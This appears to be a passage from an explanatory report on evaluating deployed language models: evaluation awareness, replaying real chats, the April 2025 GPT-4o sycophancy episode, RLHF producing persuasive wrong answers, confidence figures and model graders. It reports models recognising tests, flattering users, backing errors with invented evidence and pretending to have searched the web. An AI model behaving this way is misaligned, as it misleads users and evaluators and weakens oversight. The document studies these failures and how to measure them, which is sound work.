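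|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone grades or oversees it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The model relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". This may explain why it did much better than the models in EvalDetectBench, where many of the real transcripts were coding sessions and probably looked more like tests. Keeping a test private can prevent contamination, but a model can still recognise the format. Two of OpenAI's tests were private, and the model recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each as tests.

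### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues used replays to predict how a new model would behave after release. They took recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the replies with each kind of misbehaviour. The distribution of these test inputs is much closer to $p^*$ than that of prompts written for a test.

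The comparison test consisted of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the comparison test did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

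They also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the research set-up and the real product caused most of the largest errors, and changes in users' requests mattered less. If the same model can behave so differently in two technical environments, the undated changes in how providers serve their models could also affect their behaviour.

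Outsiders can't see a provider's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested predictions based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these older requests were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ones. They still give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common. All of these results come from the company that makes the models, and they leave out business customers and users who had not agreed to share their data.

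### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' ratings hiding a decline involves sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

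In OpenAI's account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

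Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had no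 announcement to explain it.

The trial's users came from the deployment distribution and made their own requests, which most tests can't offer. But the trial used the wrong loss function, because it measured whether users liked the answers rather than whether the answers were good for them. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without correcting this problem.

OpenAI wrote that users were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier. A model that agrees too readily probably does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a partner than to someone choosing a font. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

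### Why ratings can rise as answers get worse

Ratings depend on how often answers are right and on how often users approve of wrong ones. Suppose users approve of 80% of right answers both before and after an update. The update lowers the share of right answers from 90% to 80% but makes wrong answers more appealing, so approval of them rises from 40% to 70%. Overall approval then rises from 76% to 78%. If the provider trains the next version on these ratings, it will reinforce the decline in accuracy, a feedback loop like those in performative prediction.

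People seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who could choose between models chose a sycophantic one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better.

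*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. In ordinary use, these conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concerns in about 9% of them. Some users complained that its praise had become meaningless, while others valued the support. People who join such discussions have often already noticed the problem, so the study can't show what share of all users would notice it.

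### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An earlier experiment suggested that training on human approval can make factual errors harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well on predicted human ratings. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs.

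The researchers paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how training affected their approval. The last two columns cover only cases that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
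|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing but invented evidence. The incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

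In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. It cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with general chatbot ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

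The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it affects the finding about human evaluators less. Evaluators who had the story in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the models' persuasive wrong answers, regardless of how the models came to write them. A doctor with three minutes to check a summary of a long record is in a similar position.

### Stated confidence

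A doctor cannot rely on a language model's probabilities to show when it is likely to be wrong. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. If a model gives "heart attack" 45% and "myocardial infarction" 40%, neither wording reaches 50%, although the diagnosis has a combined probability of 85%. A wrong dose can also have a high probability because it is common in similar sentences.

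The model can also write that it is "90% sure". It generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the figure matches its accuracy only if training has made it do so. A hospital can check whether these figures are calibrated on questions whose answers it knows, but as with classifiers, the result may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Fluent wording can make a made-up claim look like a fact. Bajaj describes the New York lawyer who in 2023 submitted a brief citing six court cases that did not exist, all supplied by ChatGPT. The citations looked just like real ones, so he could not have caught the problem by reading them carefully and needed to look the cases up.

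### Expert samples and model-based graders

The GPT-4o episode shows why developers should listen to experts, some of whom sensed a problem that the measurements did not show. But informal conversations with a model can't give an error rate, and Wen and colleagues warn that persuasive errors can fool developers who check only a few examples. A random audit is more reliable if the experts have enough time and something to check against. For the story questions, the correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. A hospital's reviewer should compare each claim in a summary with the patient's record. Because tasks differ so much, the hospital also needs a separate sample for each important task.

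This is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 models to label misbehaviour by other models in the GPT-5 series. A grader with similar training may share the graded model's misconceptions and accept the resulting errors.

Suppose that a grader detects 80% of ordinary errors but only 20% of errors that come from a shared misconception, and never rejects a correct answer. The table shows its results for 1,000 answers before and after an update:

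| | Ordinary errors | Shared misconceptions | All errors | Errors the grader detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 10 | 100 | 74 |
| After the update | 60 | 90 | 150 | 66 |

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. That works only if the judge misses the same share of errors both times. In one case, the share rises from 26% to 56%, so the judge reports an improvement even though the model makes 50% more errors.

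The hospital can detect this by having experts check a random sample of the answers the grader accepted. In 100 of these answers, they should find about three errors before the update and nine after it. They need to repeat the check whenever the model, the grader or the requests change, because the grader is also a model and can fail after a shift without warning.
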